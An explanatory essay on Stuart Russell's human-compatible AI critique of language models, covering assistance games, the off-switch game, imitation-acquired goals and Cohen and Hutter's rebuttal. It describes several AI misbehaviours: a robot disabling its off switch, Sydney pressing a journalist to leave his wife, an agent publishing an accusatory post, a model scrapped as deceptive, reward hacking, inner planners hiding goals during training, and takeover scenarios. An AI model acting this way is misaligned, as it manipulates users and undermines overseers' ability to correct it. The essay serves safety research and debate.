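# The human-compatible AI researchers' critique of large language models

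## The critics, the systems they criticise and what they would build instead

Human-compatible AI researchers object to the way companies build systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are based on large language models. Developers train these models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable parameters, to predict text. The researchers argue that a machine trained to imitate people may take on human goals, that nobody can identify those goals by inspecting the parameters, and that later safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. They conclude that companies should have to prove, before release, that a system will stay within defined limits.

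The main author of the critique is Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. The first edition, in the mid-1990s, closed with a chapter on what would happen if the field succeeded. Russell thought then that dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find safeguards on the way, as he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026). He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, when he could see the outline of a route to machines that match people at everything but no plan for keeping control of them.

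In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is based at Berkeley and, according to CHAI (2022), has branches at Michigan and Cornell. CHAI's stated goal is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", and it lists Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its sponsors. Russell means "provably" literally and wants mathematical guarantees. His public language has grown blunter. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting companies play "Russian roulette" with everyone on earth, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*.

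"The human-compatible AI camp" is a convenient name for Russell, CHAI and their close collaborators, but they have no shared position on language models. Some want to replace them, and others want to train them better. The camp also overlaps with industry. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote one of its founding papers, listed OpenAI as an affiliation on the title page.

### The standard model and King Midas

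The camp's older complaint is about AI design in general, not language. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. A route planner gets a destination and a quantity to minimise, such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a numerical reward and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Russell borrows the term "standard model" from physics because control theory, statistics and economics work in the same way.

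The method works in chess, where "checkmate" captures everything the designer wants, but it fails in the open world because people cannot write down their objectives completely and correctly. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food, drink and family. A machine told to stop climate change might eliminate humans because they cause it. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) applies the same worry to a carelessly worded prompt given to an advanced AI.

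Greater competence makes the problem worse, because a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to gather resources and to block anyone who might interfere with that objective. Russell's favourite present-day example is the social media feed. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks learns to make users more predictable, and so possibly more extreme. The evidence for this is weaker than his confidence suggests. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he bases the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and blames the platforms' secrecy for the lack of large-scale tests.

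### A machine that does not know what we want

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell bases his alternative on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The assistance game formalises these principles. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it as it observes what the person does, asks for and forbids.

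In his slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses an off switch to show why a robot should be uncertain about what its owner wants. He imagines a robot sent out for coffee. If fetching coffee is its whole objective, being switched off means failure, so its best plan includes disabling the switch. A robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants does better by leaving the switch alone. She will reach for it only if the robot is doing something she considers wrong, and the robot's objective is to avoid doing such things, whatever they turn out to be.

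Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Let U be the plan's value to the human, with being off worth zero. Suppose, for example, the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that U = 10 and a 20% chance that U = −20, because the quickest way to the coffee may involve something its owner would hate. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Deferring to an owner who judges correctly is worth 8, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch working. In general, the theorem shows that with a rational human the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

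The result depends heavily on what is assumed about the human. Suppose the owner makes mistakes at the same rate whether the plan is good or bad. With the same numbers, the robot does better by ignoring her once she errs more than one time in three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler alone inside, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The incentive to defer also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of its estimate. If it is completely certain, any expected human error makes deferring the worse choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

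A larger gap is that the theorem gives no method for putting the right objective into a neural network. It describes a machine that already aims at the human's good while being uncertain what that good is. Russell himself lists further open problems: people act against their own preferences, they disagree with one another, and their preferences change, sometimes because of a machine.

For years the framework also had a reputation for handling only toy problems, since earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) scaled it up to house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible houses. Only the human player sees the blueprint. The algorithm trains a network to predict both the blueprint and the player's next moves, then searches ahead for helpful actions. The assistant cut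 the number of actions a simulated player took from 245 to 179, while assistants trained by imitation saved about five. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

That is a real advance on the toy problems, but a blueprint is much more clearly defined than a person's wishes. The study also includes no assistant trained on human ratings, the method its approach is meant to replace. In a talk a year earlier, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell conceded that nobody could yet tell users to replace ChatGPT with an assistance-game solver.

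He has also come to regret the word "alignment", which he says he first used in 2014. In an October 2026 interview summarised in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he complained that people hear it as a call for machines that know exactly what we want. He considers such knowledge unattainable, and the assistance game is his way of doing without it.

### How developers make a language model

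Developers build a language model in stages, and the critique makes a different complaint about each.

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, an idea that dates back to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov in 1913. A model that counts only pairs of words assigns a higher probability to "happy birthday" than to "happy under", but the text it generates barely resembles English. Larger models produce much better text. According to Russell, the 2023 version of ChatGPT predicted each word from the preceding 3,000, using 175 billion parameters fitted to several hundred billion words. He treats pretraining as a case of imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce another agent's behaviour. Somebody chose each word in the training text, usually for a purpose, and Russell's newest and most contested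 claim is that the model may acquire purposes too during pretraining.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Paid workers work in pairs to write conversations, one playing the user and the other a polite, helpful machine, and the developers train the model further on these conversations. The model is still learning to imitate people, now polite and helpful ones, so the same claim applies.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank alternative answers and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people rank highly. Russell told the senators that RLHF makes dangerous answers less frequent but does not eliminate them. Laidlaw and colleagues add that raters can be fooled, so the method rewards answers that merely look helpful, and that scoring one reply at a time discourages the model from asking what the user meant. In November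 2026 Russell still warned that chatbots trained to please may give people wrong answers that they want to hear, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

Outcome-based reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training. Developers set tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a set of tests, let the model make many attempts, and adjust its parameters to make the successful kind more likely. They don't reward the model for resembling human writing at this stage. Russell's descriptions are slightly out of date. He told Handelsblatt that reasoning models combine language models with classical algorithms that search through possible steps of thought, which leaves out how developers train them.

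The omission matters because this stage repeats the standard model. People write down an objective, here a test suite or a grader, and optimisation finds whatever satisfies it, including reward hacks, which are tricks that earn the score without doing the job. Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). So Russell's King Midas argument, which he developed for other machines, fits the newest part of language-model training better than his argument about imitation does.

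Russell's doubts about whether language models can reach general intelligence have not held up well. In 2023 he told the Senate that such models could not deliberate before answering or reliably add long numbers, and they have since overcome both limits. His safety argument does not depend on those limits, and a more capable system with unknown goals should trouble him more.

### Why he thinks language models are worse

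In 2022 Russell still thought the danger came from objectives "that we ourselves have inserted", and saw no need to suppose that a machine would come up with its own. A year later he told the senators that the situation with language models was worse than the Midas problem, because "we don't even know what their objectives are". Engineers can look up the objective of a standard-model system, argue about it and rewrite it, but they can't look up the objectives that a model has acquired through imitation.

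The contrast is real, but Russell overstates it. Knowing a system's objective means knowing what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the network learned. For example, members of Russell's own group showed that an average player can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs with an odd but legal style of play, even though the objective of Go is clear. Developers now also train language models with outcome-based rewards on top of imitation, so a current model has a written objective that may be wrong, in addition to whatever it learned in pretraining. Russell's 2024 remark that language models "are not optimizing a fixed objective" therefore describes only part of their training.

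Russell told the Senate that he saw no obvious way to fix the problems of imitation without giving up on language models, in their present form, as the route to general-purpose AI. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues, who belong to the same camp, end their paper by sketching an assistance game for language models. One model plays the user, a second judges whether the task was done, and a third is the assistant. If imitation gives language models goals, all three would have them.

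Tests can evidently catch a bad model. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said. Most of the critique depends on a harder question, which is whether tests can confirm that a good model is safe.

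The critique consists of five claims. The first is the most original, but the fourth could be true without it. If nobody can inspect a system and training only reduces its bad behaviour, nobody can guarantee that it will behave well, wherever the bad behaviour came from. The fifth also depends on the legal premise that the seller bears the burden of proof, as with aircraft and medicines.

1. Imitation may yield goals. A model that learns to reproduce the writing of people with purposes may come to pursue such purposes on its own account.
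2. Nobody can read those goals. The model is a black box: engineers can inspect every parameter and still not understand the workings well enough to predict what it will do.
3. Later training cannot reliably remove them. Fine-tuning and RLHF make unwanted behaviour less frequent, and some of it remains.
4. So developers cannot make a high-confidence statement about such a system, meaning a claim that it will not do a certain thing, backed by an argument whose assumptions a regulator can check.
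5. So the law must demand one. Governments should define behavioural red lines, acts that no AI system may perform whoever asks for them, such as copying itself without permission, and keep a system off the market until its developer has shown that it will not cross them.

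## How learning to imitate people could give a model human goals

Russell's written testimony to the Senate in July 2023 gives the fullest version of the argument that imitation may produce goals. He argues that each word a person writes is a decision, that people usually make these decisions to serve a larger goal, and that the model learns to reproduce them. A journalist wants to hold the reader's attention and keep a job, a candidate wants high office, and a suitor wants to be accepted. Russell calls each of these purposes a "mode" of writing, and he thinks it reasonable to expect that a model will learn the modes too.

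He compares this with multilingual models, which learn a separate pattern for each language even though developers train them on text in many languages mixed together. In the same way, a model might learn one pattern for selling and another for courting. Once something in a conversation activates one of these goal-seeking patterns, the model tends to produce whatever words would achieve the goal.

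The comparison supports only part of Russell's argument. It shows that a model can sort its training text by a hidden property that nobody has labelled, but selling, unlike writing in French, aims at an outcome. To be seeking a sale, a model has to work out why a particular customer is hesitating and what would change her mind. It could learn how sales letters sound, with their discounts and deadlines, without learning to do this.

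### What next-word training rewards

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for the probability that a model gives to each word in the light of the words before it. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over the training text:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

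Here xᵢ is the i-th word of a document. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.7 to the loss, and if it gave the word a probability of 0.01, the word adds about 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continue each piece of text. The formula has no term for sales, votes or marriages, so persuading someone does not lower the loss.

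So any goals have to come in through the writers. Andreas models a body of text as the work of a population of agents, each with beliefs and desires, who form an intention to communicate and then write something that carries it out. Keeping only the goals, which is a simplification, gives a mixture:

p(text) = Σ_g p(g) p(text | g)

The term p(g) is the share of writing that people do with goal g, and p(text | g) is the probability that a writer with that goal would produce this text. A prompt changes the shares. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new weight on a goal is

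p(g | prompt) = p(g) p(prompt | g) / Σ_h p(h) p(prompt | h)

where h runs over all the goals. The best prediction of what comes next averages over the goals using these new weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of all writing comes from people trying to win somebody's love, and that a certain prompt is 200 times as likely to occur in that writing as in other writing. Courtship then gets a weight of 0.01 × 200 = 2, against 0.99 for everything else, so the prompt raises the probability of courtship from 1% to 2 / 2.99, or about 67%.

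The example also shows why training pushes a model to infer goals. Suppose a suitor would write a particular next word half the time and anyone else would write it 1% of the time. A model that has used the prompt to update its weights on who is writing gives the word a probability of about 0.34, for a loss of 1.1. A model that ignores the prompt gives it 0.015, for a loss of 4.2. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce such losses over billions of words.

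Once the model starts writing, its own words become part of the context. If its first reply is ten times more likely to come from a suitor than from anyone else, the weight on courtship rises from 0.67 to about 0.95 without further input from the user. If the first reply sounds like something else, the weight drops. A perfect predictor in this position would settle into courtship in about two-thirds of conversations and into something else in the rest. Andreas argues more generally that a model begins with no commitment to any set of beliefs and picks up information about the supposed speaker bit by bit, partly at random, as it generates each word.

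### Do real networks work like the formula?

Andreas tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed a set of statements A, others believed a different set B, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling who wrote which. A linear readout of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-believers, the network wrote like an A-believer 89% of the time.

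He also reviews a less artificial case, a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy. By fixing that neuron's value high or low, the researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews. An intention to praise or complain is a very modest goal, but the network had learned it from text alone, and it controlled what the network wrote.

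Two studies examine this updating directly. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a language model a growing list of first-person statements from one persona, such as a psychopathic one, and asks for another statement. The researchers represent the model's internal state as a weighted combination of three persona directions. By the end of the list, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures a model's surprise, which is the same per-word loss, at text written in character. When the prompt names the character, surprise is low from the first word. Under a plain prompt, it starts much higher and falls over several dozen tokens, as one would expect if the model were inferring who is speaking.

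That is good support for the shape of the formula, but not for its exact numbers. Nobody knows the starting weights in a model trained on much of the internet, so we can't check whether its updates are the right size, and the second study describes its Bayesian interpretation as speculative. Both studies also concern personas, which include much besides goals.

### The argument from simplicity

In his 2024 talk, Russell reached the same conclusion more briefly by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. He argued that a system trained to imitate a goal-driven one is likely to develop something resembling whatever produced the data.

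Chess illustrates how learning to imitate people could plausibly give a model human goals. A program that must predict a grandmaster's moves in positions it has never seen cannot rely on memory alone. The compact solution is to look for moves that lead to a win, as the grandmaster does. Similarly, a language model would need less space to store a rule for finding words that sell than to store every sales letter ever written.

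One weakness of Russell's argument is that nothing guarantees that training finds the simplest imitator. A patchwork of shallow habits can predict text quite well. Andreas gives an example from a 2022 model, which wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her as a child. No author with consistent beliefs would write both. This weakness has shrunk as models have improved, because a patchwork has more trouble staying coherent over a long document.

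The other weakness is more serious. The "system" being imitated is millions of people with different purposes, so the simplest account of all their writing contains no single purpose. It contains a way to work out what a particular writer wants and a way to write as someone who wanted that would. An imitator that resembles its source in this respect takes its goal afresh from each document or conversation. Russell's argument is convincing up to this point, but it doesn't by itself lead to a machine with an agenda of its own.

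Even so, his language has become firmer. CNN (2023) quoted him in May 2023 as saying that we don't know whether the models have internal goals of their own. That July he told the senators they "may be forming their own objectives". By the following summer he was saying "you're going to get goals inside the large language model". His argument changed little over those fourteen months.

### Sydney

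Russell's main example is a long conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and Sydney, a Bing search chatbot that Microsoft had built on a pre-release version of GPT-4. Sydney spent pages declaring its love for Roose, insisting that he did not love his wife and urging him to leave her. Each time Roose changed the subject, to garden rakes or programming languages, Sydney returned to romance. Russell thinks something in the conversation had activated a "marry me" goal. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, after which the system wiped the context.

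The mixture explains the persistence rather well. Each declaration of love stayed in the context and made the next one more likely, and a question about rakes was weak evidence against several pages of them. The mixture also explains why Microsoft's remedy made sense. Clearing the context doesn't change the model's parameters, but it returns the mixture weights to what they were before the conversation began.

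It is less clear whether Sydney was *seeking* anything. It did address the obvious obstacle, Roose's marriage, but it kept repeating nearly identical sentences to a man who was clearly trying to get away. A person who badly wanted to win him over would have tried something else. That looks more like an obsessive style of speech than a plan to marry him. Sydney was also a finished chat product, so we can't tell how much of its behaviour came from pretraining and how much from what Microsoft and OpenAI did afterwards.

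Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have since proposed an account that overlaps with Russell's but is more optimistic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters. Later training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so a user who talks to a chatbot is talking to something roughly like a character in a story. This account deals with whole characters, whereas Russell's deals with single purposes. Because a character has scruples and loyalties, choosing a good one might also give the model decent goals. The paper therefore suggests adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data. Russell does not try to use imitated goals this way, because he regards them as a defect of the whole method.

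Russell gave a newer example at a summit in February 2026, according to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*. An AI agent had offered code to a Python library, and a developer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing the developer of bias and ego, and later took the post down. Russell's point is that plenty of human programmers have done the same. Unlike Sydney, the agent could act on the outside world, and a real person had to deal with the consequences. But as evidence about goals, the case is limited in the same way as Sydney's, because it shows a model behaving like an aggrieved person in a situation where people often feel aggrieved.

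### Whose coffee is it?

Russell said in an April 2023 talk that if models do learn human goals, whether this would put them on our side depends on the kind of goal. The blog New Savanna partly transcribed the talk, including this passage, in *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023).

Russell calls a goal common if everybody is happy whoever achieves it, as with painting a wall or mitigating climate change. Other goals are "indexical", a word that philosophers use for expressions like "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who is speaking. Russell's goal of drinking coffee in the morning is indexical, because it isn't met if a robot drinks the coffee. So is the goal of becoming ruler of the universe, since it matters a great deal whether the ruler is Russell or the robot. He concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment", because humans have a great many indexical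 goals and a machine that copies them competes with the people it copied them from.

The assistance game uses the same evidence differently. In the Future of Life Institute's account, a robot that watches a woman's morning routine should learn that coffee matters to her, without coming to value coffee itself. It then makes her some. An imitator that watched the same routine would learn to pick up the cup. Next-word training is like imitation because it preserves the first person. When the training text contains "I want", the model lowers its loss by predicting "I want". Nothing in the formula changes this to "she wants, so I should help".

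This is why Russell told the senators that a language model may properly pursue human-like goals on behalf of humans, "but not on its own behalf". He also said that almost any personal goal, from finding a spouse to becoming rich and powerful, would cause trouble in a machine. In 2024 he said that when an AI system tries to get a human to marry it, that is "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". The goal is deviant because the machine pursues it for itself. People don't object to matchmaking software, which helps its users find spouses.

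One reasonable objection is that people also often write on behalf of others. Lawyers draft letters for clients, nurses write notes about patients, and teachers explain fractions to children. A model that imitates this writing picks up goals of helping other people, and supervised fine-tuning adds more such writing. Imitation should therefore supply both these goals and self-serving ones, and Russell gives no estimate of the proportions. He could answer that a few self-serving goals are enough to make a sufficiently capable system dangerous, though Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who see reinforcement learning as the real danger, reply that a good imitator stays within the range of what people would do.

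Russell's latest version of the argument concerns the indexical goal of self-preservation. In New Delhi in November 2026, he said that AI that learns from humans is acquiring our survival instinct, and that this would give it a reason to act pre-emptively against people if it faced a general threat (Hindustan Times, *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, 2026). The coffee robot in his off-switch story values survival only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. A model that had copied the instinct would have survival as a goal in itself, whatever its task, so giving it harmless tasks would offer no protection.

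### Goals that contradict one another

Millions of people wrote the training text, for perhaps thousands of different purposes, and Russell sees no reason why the goals a model learns from it should be consistent. Depending on how each conversation has gone, a model may try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every day, and Russell warns that a slant common to their conversations could move public opinion in ways that nobody chose. His example is a slow rise in hostility towards China that makes nuclear war more likely "for no good reason". The population could also polarise if different people activate opposite goals in the model. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he adds that a model may acquire a "point of view" on particular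 topics. He distinguishes these effects from the manipulation he attributes to social media, where the company at least chose the objective.

The China scenario requires a slant that appears in most conversations, whoever the user is. Polarisation requires the slant to flip from one user to the next, which is much more likely if the model imitates a mixture of authors. A user who writes like a climate sceptic makes sceptical authors more likely, so the model continues as one of them might, and a user worried about climate change gets the reverse. This could harden opinion on both sides even if the model only agrees with each user and has no goal of persuasion. Russell had no measurements of either danger in 2023, and he asked that researchers get access to the systems so that somebody could make them.

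### Three things "the model has a goal" can mean

People who argue about whether language models have goals often agree about the facts but mean different things by "goal". The word has at least three meanings here, and Russell's argument is much stronger for some than for others.

The model may *represent* a goal, meaning that something in its internal state tracks what a writer is after, and that researchers can read it off or change it. A crime novelist represents a murderer's goals in this sense without sharing them. Next-word training rewards this ability directly, and Andreas's encyclopedia and the Amazon neuron are small working examples. The argument that imitation produces such representations is about as strong as arguments about neural networks get.

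The model may *act out* a goal in some contexts, producing the words or actions that would serve it. The argument also supports this possibility, because once the weight on courtship is high, predicting the next word means predicting what a suitor would do next, and the better the model predicts, the more competently it courts. Acting out a goal can have real effects even if it is only simulation. A simulated sales pitch can sell things, and the developer really did have a hostile blog post written about him. Good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't rule out this kind of acting. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona which hardly shows when a model is playing its default assistant may appear strongly when the model is prompted to adopt it.

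Or the model may *pursue* a goal across contexts. The goal would then steer it even in unrelated conversations that contain no hint of it, and the model might do something in one conversation to bring about a result in another. Most people take Russell to mean this when he talks about machines with goals of their own, but the modes argument doesn't show that a model would do this. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because in the mixture every new conversation starts again from the original weights. A model that argues for climate action in one conversation and against it in the next is not pursuing either aim. Andreas similarly argues that we should not expect a model trained on people who disagree to have beliefs of its own, because the beliefs belong to the individuals it is modelling at the time.

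Imitation might still contribute to lasting goals of this kind in two ways. The first is through goals that practically all writers share. If every writer wanted to stay alive, no prompt could reduce the weight on that goal by pointing to a different sort of author, which makes survival the best candidate Russell could have picked. But training can teach only what affects the choice of words, and the will to live has very little effect on the wording of a product review. It shows up in text where somebody is under threat. A model should therefore be expected to act as if it wants to survive mainly when its situation resembles such text, which is again a goal in the acting-out sense. Laboratory tests so far have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw such behaviour almost vanish when prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, while another team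 saw models protect other models without any such prompting.

The other way is through the training that follows imitation. If Marks and colleagues are right, developers take a model that can play many characters and make it play one of them almost all the time. That character's goals would then appear in nearly every conversation, because the model would no longer draw on the full range of human writers. Later training would thus make permanent the goals that the model learned by imitation. This diagnosis differs from Russell's because it puts much of the responsibility on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also means that a developer who chose the character well might end up with a model whose lasting goals are good.

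However, a model can cause serious harm without lasting goals. Sydney could only talk, and limiting it to five prompts before wiping its context was enough to contain it. An agent with an email account, a web browser and several hours to work can do much more within a single context, and it can finish acting out a bad goal before anybody resets it.

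## The case that imitation is safe and that reinforcement learning is the danger

The most direct challenge to Russell's argument comes from his own centre, CHAI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced machine that learned by imitating people would very probably not cause human extinction, and that the danger comes from machines that developers train to be as competent as possible. The Oxford Martin School's *‘Regulating advanced AI systems’ with Michael Cohen* (2024) lists Cohen as a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. Marcus Hutter is at Google DeepMind. They rebut six arguments for the danger of imitation. None of the six is Russell's, but their main point bears on his as well.

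No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore differ from the people it imitates in both ways, and anyone could tell it apart from them. But training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation needs to explain very carefully how the training fails.

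The next-word loss shows roughly how strongly training pushes a model away from inhuman behaviour. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 1% to words that no person would write. The words that people did write share the other 99%, which adds about 0.01 to the loss per word, or 10 billion over a trillion words. Training will easily correct an error that large. But if the model gives those inhuman words a probability of one in a trillion, this adds only about 1 to the loss over the whole trillion words, and training will do almost nothing to correct it. Training therefore pushes very strongly against common inhuman behaviour but hardly at all against very rare inhuman behaviour, even though a single instance could be catastrophic.

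Critics also object to the first premise because nobody has ever had unlimited power over everyone else, so there is no record of what people would do with it. Some would surely use it to rule. Cohen and Hutter can concede this and still keep their conclusion about extinction, because a tyrant wants subjects, but the machine might then rule us as badly as a person would.

### A planner inside the imitator

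In most of the accounts that Cohen and Hutter reject, some subroutine inside the imitator turns out to have goals and hijacks the output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for decades, gave the shortest version on Twitter in January 2023. He argued that a machine that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way. Because the best way to achieve most ends is to gain control over people, the argument goes, the subroutine will presumably discover this and seek that control.

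Cohen and Hutter reply that there are two kinds of planning. People plan in a way that is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and an imitator has to reproduce this because its training text is full of it. The other kind searches for the best plan that all available resources could support. An imitator that used it to predict people would predict them badly, because people don't pursue ordinary goals, such as selling a used car, by first taking control of the world.

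Their second, more fundamental reply is that an imitator can compute a plan without carrying it out. A planner takes a goal, a set of available actions and a description of how those actions affect the world, and it returns a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and spend money from a bank account, the planner returns a list of keystrokes. No computers get made, because nobody has pressed the keys. The list stays in memory, where the imitator uses it to predict what a person would type. Similarly, when a chess program works out its opponent's best move, it computes a plan for its own defeat but doesn't carry it out.

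Planning and acting would be the same thing for one set of inputs, in which the available actions are writing particular values into particular memory cells. The planner would then carry out its plan simply by finishing the calculation. But the imitator contains a planner only because it has to predict people, and people do not plan in terms of the memory cells of a computer that is simulating them. Predicting people therefore never requires running the planner on those inputs.

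The planner can't break out from the inside, but it may not need to. Developers now connect language models to email accounts and command lines, so the keystrokes a model predicts send real emails. If the person the model is imitating would commit fraud at this point, the agent commits it too. Cohen and Hutter's argument implies only that the fraud will be on a human scale.

In a subtler version of the plot, the planner knows it is in training, imitates people faithfully so that training doesn't change its parameters, and pursues its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a planner only has to approve predictions made by another part of the network. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should replace a part that always answers yes with a constant, or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends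 on how the network is built, and using the same parameters for planning and predicting complicates it. They also point out that the best-known version of the story took its examples from reinforcement learning, and that people then repeated it about imitators.

### Occam's razor on both sides

Russell appeals to simplicity to argue that an imitator of goal-driven people will develop something like their goals, and Cohen and Hutter use the same appeal to argue that it won't develop anything much worse.

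In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that a learner that prefers compact explanations might learn "achieve X" instead of "achieve X the way a human would", because the first is shorter, and that the surest way to achieve X may involve taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data with one model. Most of the data clearly shows ordinary human conduct, so the rule would have to be "do what a human would do, except in contexts A, B and C, where you should do whatever best achieves X, Y and Z", which is longer than "do what a human would do". They add that even the most thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the language of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world.

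They use the razor again on a planner that decides how an imitator should use its computing power. Two hypotheses fit everything the planner has observed. In the first, its choices affect only the calculation it belongs to, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the second, its choices also alter a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. The razor favors the first, because the second needs an extra component to describe an influence the planner has never observed, since engineers build computers so that calculations don't affect their surroundings. The planner may know a great deal about the Earth, since it has to predict the people there, without treating the Earth as something it can change.

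This clever argument probably fails once a model learns from results. Outcome-based reinforcement learning shows the model the effects of its words, such as a file changing, a test passing or a web page loading. A planner trained this way has seen its choices affect the outside world many thousands of times, so it can no longer assume that they don't.

For a pure imitator, the two arguments from Occam's razor are compatible. The simplest account of human writing includes people's goals, as Russell argues, and has people pursuing them half-heartedly, as Cohen and Hutter argue. But nobody can measure which rules are simplest for a network with billions of parameters, and both arguments describe a learner that does its job very well. Cohen and Hutter consider whether a messy system might learn a rule close to the right one, and reply that an advanced algorithm would make the small correction,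 but this is less reassuring for a mediocre algorithm.

### What a good imitator could still do

Cohen and Hutter ask whether an excellent imitator of humans would kill everybody, while Russell is concerned with harms short of extinction, such as Sydney urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Humans do such things, and they also commit blackmail, spread propaganda and stage coups, so an imitator could do all of these and still pass as human. "Imitation learning is not alignment" and "imitation learning is probably existentially safe" can therefore both be true.

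Both can also be true of self-preservation. Frightened people do strike first, so Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't rule out the pre-emptive attack that Russell warned about in New Delhi. It implies only that a faithful copy of a frightened person would not kill everyone.

One of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals does address goals that a model merely acts out. Suppose a model generates text as if it were writing a story about a superintelligence that conquers the world. They point out that the human author it is imitating doesn't know how to conquer the world. The story will describe a victory but won't contain a plan that works, even if somebody connects the character's actions to the internet. By this argument, the damage is limited to roughly what human authors can devise, which is more reassuring about extinction than about fraud.

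The cap is weaker when many copies of a model are running. A person with a slight grudge against China passes it on to a few dozen acquaintances, but a model with the same grudge can talk to hundreds of millions of people. Each conversation might look perfectly human while their combined effect has no human precedent, so the fact that no human has ever caused a particular harm would not be reassuring.

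Imperfect imitators are a harder case still, because they depart from human conduct somewhere and the main argument doesn't show where. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study one special kind, which can ask the person it is copying what to do and asks less and less often as it learns. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability stays below a known bound with the imitator in charge. A chatbot, by contrast, doesn't ask a human author when it is unsure how one would continue. It picks a word, and any mistake becomes part of its context.

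### Planners with a reason to take control

Russell accepts the other half of Cohen's case. He and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, were among the five co-authors of an article published in *Science* in April 2024. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) singles out what it calls long-term planning agents, which are systems that choose their actions for the sake of results far in the future. Reinforcement learning is the obvious way to build one.

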